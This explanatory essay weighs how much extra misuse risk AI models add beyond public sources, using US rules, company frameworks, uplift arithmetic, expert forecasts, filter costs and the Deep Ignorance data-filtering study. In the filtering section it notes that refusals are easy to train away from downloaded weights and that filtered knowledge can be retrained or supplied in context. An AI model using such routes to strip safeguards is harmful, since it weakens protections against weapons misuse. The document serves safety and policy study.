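In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency of the US Department of Commerce, assessed how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed models and other existing technology. It found too little evidence either to justify restricting the open-weight models then available or to rule out future restrictions. It advised the government to monitor the risks and prepare to act. Someone who thought developers should have to prove their models safe could have used the same evidence to support restrictions.

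In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have barred developers from releasing the largest models if they posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as the use of mass-casualty weapons. The bill did not count harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from public sources other than the models it covered. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

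A year later he signed SB 53, which mainly requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. OpenAI aims to comply through its *Frontier Governance Framework*. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage, in a single incident. It excludes the risk from information that is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model). New York amended its RAISE Act in 2026 to bring it close to California's law, and Anterola and colleagues give the same harm threshold for both.

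The two Californian exemptions can lead to different results for the same chatbot answer. Suppose a chatbot repeats the full method for baking a difficult loaf, which appears in only one journal article full of technical terms. SB 1047's exemption would probably not have applied, because an ordinary person might never find the article. SB 53's exemption probably does apply, because the method is already public in much the same form.

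If the chatbot combines facts from 20 popular baking sites into a plan for one person's kitchen, an ordinary person could still access every fact, so a developer could have claimed SB 1047's exemption. Under SB 53, the developer would have to point to something public that resembles the plan, and no page does. On this reading, "substantially similar form" lets a developer make the availability claim for text that a model repeats but not for text that it puts together, much as Judge Warren did in the hydrogen bomb case. But the law doesn't define the phrase, and a court might decide that the plan is similar enough to the 20 sites combined.

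| Rule | What it compares the model with | Whether other AI models count |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Search engines, textbooks and similar resources | No |
| Anthropic, 2026, lower threshold | Nothing named | Not stated |
| Anthropic, 2026, higher threshold | A world with the best AI models of 2023 | Only those of 2023 or earlier |
| OpenAI, 2025, High | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 | Only those of 2021 or earlier |
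| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Public sources within an ordinary person's reach | Only models outside the bill's scope |
| SB 53 | Public sources with substantially similar information | No |

The rules also set different thresholds for harm. An attack that killed 60 people would be a catastrophe under California's definition, but OpenAI reserves the term "severe harm" for thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. California's exemption may matter most for smaller attacks, because public information is most plentiful for simple poisons and explosives.

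### Restricting a model that adds nothing

A person can reject premise 4 outright. A shopkeeper who sells beer to a child is legally responsible for the sale and can be fined even if the shop next door would have sold it. By the same reasoning, a company should not help someone who is trying to make a weapon, even if that person could get the same help elsewhere.

Defenders of premise 4 can reply that such a law works because it binds every shop, and that if only one shop obeyed it, the child would go to another. This is a good reason not to expect much from one company's refusals, but it supports a rule that covers all companies rather than no rule at all.

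The reply also ignores what people expect of a seller who knows a customer's intentions. Few would object to a hardware shop selling rope, but many would object if the customer had announced a plan to hurt someone with it, even if the same rope were on sale everywhere. A company is in a similar position when a chatbot user describes such a plan. This supports refusing that user, but gives much less support to withholding the model from everyone, since most people have no such plan.

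### From a small addition to no restriction

Most people who argue about premise 4 accept that added risk matters but disagree about how much is enough to justify restricting a model. Sceptics usually argue that because the model adds little, there is no reason to restrict it.

If a person has a 70% chance of completing each step of a ten-step task after completing the ones before, their chance of finishing the task is 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%. If a model modestly raises the chance at each step, to 80%, the chance of finishing almost quadruples, to 10.7%.

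An eleventh step, at which only 1% of people succeed and the model doesn't help, illustrates the skill-barrier claim. It lowers the chance of finishing to 0.028% without the model and 0.107% with it. The ratio stays the same, but the difference shrinks from 7.9 percentage points to about 0.08.

Anterola and colleagues calculate risk as the number of attempts in a year, times the chance that each succeeds, times the harm from a success. So whether 0.08 points is too little to matter also depends on the number of attempts and the harm.

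| Attempts a year | Extra successes with ten steps | Extra successes with the eleventh step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8 | 0.008 |
| 10,000 | 791 | 7.9 |

If ten people a year try the eleven-step task and each success costs society $1 billion, the model adds an expected loss of about $7.9 million a year. That would justify a restriction that cost legitimate users $2 million a year, but not one that cost them $50 million. If each success cost only $1 million, the expected loss would be $7,900 a year, and hardly any restriction would be justified. Sceptics can therefore be right that a model that adds little should not be restricted, but their argument needs figures for the number of attempts, the harm and the cost of the restriction, which they seldom give.

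A small gain at the hardest step raises the chance of finishing more than the same gain at an easier step. Raising one of the 70% steps to 71% increases that chance by about 1.4%, whereas raising the last step from 1% to 2% doubles it. Anterola and colleagues therefore want a common threshold for biology to count only uplift at the bottlenecks, which they place mainly in physical and hands-on work. They think models already help with planning about as much as tests can show, and that more help there may change little.

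They also warn that a bottleneck can be easier to get past than it seems. If the eleventh step has five independent routes, each with a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 4.9%. Counting only one route would understate the risk almost fivefold, with or without the model.

A model could also increase the number of attempts. Suppose a chatbot makes the task look feasible, and 15 people a year try it instead of 10. The expected number of successes rises by half even if each person's chance of success stays the same, so the equivalence claim could be true while the model added risk. None of the controlled studies could have detected this, because the researchers recruited everyone who took part.

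The calculation is easier for computer crime, where there are records of attacks and losses. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate of $500 billion in worldwide damage a year without AI. On their assumptions, public access to the most advanced models would add about $68 billion, compared with the $1 billion they use as a reference point. The $68 billion figure leaves out any help AI gives defenders. If AI let defenders cancel out all the extra phishing and other routine attacks, about $18 billion would remain. But many of the inputs are their own guesses, including how much each way of releasing a model changes the harm, so the result is more useful as a demonstration of the method than as an estimate.

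For biology they decline to give a figure, because there have been too few attacks to estimate one. Even Anthropic's more limited test, which treated a doubling of scores in trials with experts as a warning sign, gave an ambiguous result. People with Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high as people without it, but the trial was small and reported without a confidence interval, so the true figure could easily be above or below two.

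### What experts think the addition is

Because the added risk has not been measured, researchers have asked people to estimate it. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if a language model could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most participants had expected no model to do this until after 2030, but o3 did it in April 2025.

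Over ten years, a risk of 0.3% a year adds up to about 3%, and a risk of 1.5% to about 14%. The extra 1.2 percentage points mean at least 1,200 more deaths a year on average, since each such epidemic would kill at least 100,000 people. If the median expert is right, the added risk is too large to ignore, even though such an epidemic remains very unlikely in any given year.

These are judgements, and the condition in the question was only a score on a written test. Active Site's trial gives a reason to doubt that such scores translate into laboratory success for beginners, though people with more experience might also cause an epidemic.

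The median expert thought that combining safeguards on models with mandatory screening of DNA orders would bring the risk back down to 0.4%. Screening applies to the companies that make DNA, so part of that reduction would not require restricting any model. Screening would also work against people who got all their information from a library.

### What restrictions cost

Refusals mostly affect people who mean no harm, because nearly everyone who asks about viruses is a student, a scientist or a curious member of the public. Suppose 100,000 people ask a chatbot for advanced help with virology, and ten of them intend to hurt someone. If a filter blocks nine of those ten and 1% of everyone else, it blocks about 1,000 harmless users, or about 111 for each attacker. The nine blocked attackers can still search online, so the filter denies them only what the model would have added.

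This is the best form of the objection that the information stays online. A restriction can still be useful, but its benefit can't exceed the uplift the model provides. If the equivalence claim is true, the 1,000 honest users have lost time for nothing. But if a model greatly improves the chances of the one attacker in ten who can do the laboratory work, stopping that person could be worth considerable inconvenience to everyone else.

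Companies can block fewer honest users by vetting them. Anthropic exempts trusted users from some of its filters, and wrote in 2024 that it would judge potential partners on their trustworthiness and the benefits of their work. If vetting restored access for 900 of the 1,000 honest users, the filter would block about 11 honest users for each attacker. But researchers at well-known universities will find it easier to prove who they are than students or scientists in poorer countries, and a trained attacker may also have strong credentials.

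Withholding a model's weights has other drawbacks. Tse and colleagues point out that hospitals and others with sensitive data can run an open-weight model on their own premises, that some safety research requires direct access to a model's parameters, and that defenders can adapt such models without depending on a few companies. Nobody can vet the users of an open-weight model after its release, so a developer has to weigh all these benefits against all the added risk in a single decision.

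That decision can still be made in stages. Z.AI first let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3, then widened access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Tse and colleagues also propose matching the testing effort to the likely added risk: the most intensive testing for open-weight models that surpass the best closed ones, standard testing for those that equal them, and lighter requirements for those well behind. This spares small developers a lot of work. It also means that a dangerous model could face lighter checks because a closed competitor is even more dangerous, though the framework tells developers to suspend any release that crosses a fixed red line.

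### Removing the information from the training data

A model can't provide information it never learned, so developers could filter a model's training data instead of restricting who can use it. Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tried this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text filtered to remove material related to biological threats. The models trained on filtered text did much worse on tests of that subject and about as well as the others on unrelated tests.

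The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge, as someone might after downloading an open-weight model, by training the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted relearning it for much longer than models whose makers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training. Since refusals are easy to train away, filtering seems to be one of the few safeguards that still work once anyone can download the weights.

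The protection has a large gap. When the researchers gave a filtered model the missing text along with a question, it could use that text in its answer. The text could come from the user or from a search tool, which most chatbots now have.

This result helps distinguish the kinds of assistance a model gives. A filtered model without a search tool can't supply the hazardous facts from memory or tell its user which papers contain them. It can still explain a paper the user has found, and perhaps help when an experiment fails. If most of the uplift comes from finding the right source, filtering would remove most of it. In Scale AI and SecureBio's study, novices who already had the key paper gained nothing measurable from models, which hints that finding the source does provide most of the uplift. An attacker with a few good papers would lose much less from filtering if most of the uplift comes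 from explanation and troubleshooting.

The study also weakens Zuckerberg's 2024 argument, which relied on the fact that models learn from what is already on the internet. Developers choose which parts of the internet a model learns from, and they can leave out a small part without much effect on most users, though virologists would notice the omission.

It is less clear how well filtering would work on the best models, which are far larger than those in the study. A larger model might infer some of the missing facts from the biology left in its training data. Tse and colleagues add that researchers don't yet know which training text produces which abilities, so a developer can't be sure what to remove.

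### Whether a model can help scientists and not attackers

AI companies say that their models will speed up biology, and critics reply that the same models must then be of some use to attackers. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* partly accepts this, saying that the capabilities that help scientists understand disease and develop treatments also have implications for biological security. In May 2026 the company announced Rosalind Biodefense, a programme to help trusted developers prepare for pandemics. Choosing trusted developers would make little sense if the model offered nothing that untrusted developers could misuse.

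The usual answer is that scientists have laboratories, training and colleagues, and most attackers don't. Suppose a project needs both a sound plan and competent laboratory work, and a model raises the chance of a sound plan from 40% to 60%. A research team that does competent work 90% of the time goes from a 36% chance of success to 54%. A beginner who does competent work 1% of the time goes from 0.4% to 0.6%. Both chances rise by half, but that is 18 percentage points for the team and only 0.2 for the beginner. A company could therefore truthfully claim that its model greatly benefits scientists while giving beginners negligible help.

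Scientists may also benefit from help that an attacker has no use for, such as analysing data from a clinical trial or drafting a grant application. Evidence that a model saves biologists time is therefore weak evidence that it would help an attacker make a weapon, unless the time is saved on similar work.

With this answer, the company can keep its position but must give up the original argument, because the answer relies on the skill-barrier claim and no longer on the information being online. A company that answers this way has accepted that the model gives scientists something that public sources do not, and therefore that the equivalence claim is false for scientists.

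The same difficulty affects anyone who argues both that models add nothing to public sources and that refusals heavily burden researchers. If biologists could get the same help from a search engine, a refusal would delay them by only a few minutes, so a delay of weeks means the model was providing something that search does not. Both arguments can be right only if models help researchers but not attackers, which again depends on attackers lacking skill.

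A trained biologist who wanted to cause harm would be in the position of the research team, which gained 18 points, and not of the beginner. Such people are probably very rare, but a lack of laboratories or training would not hold them back. A company that wants to help scientists then has to distinguish them from these attackers, even though both may ask the same questions.
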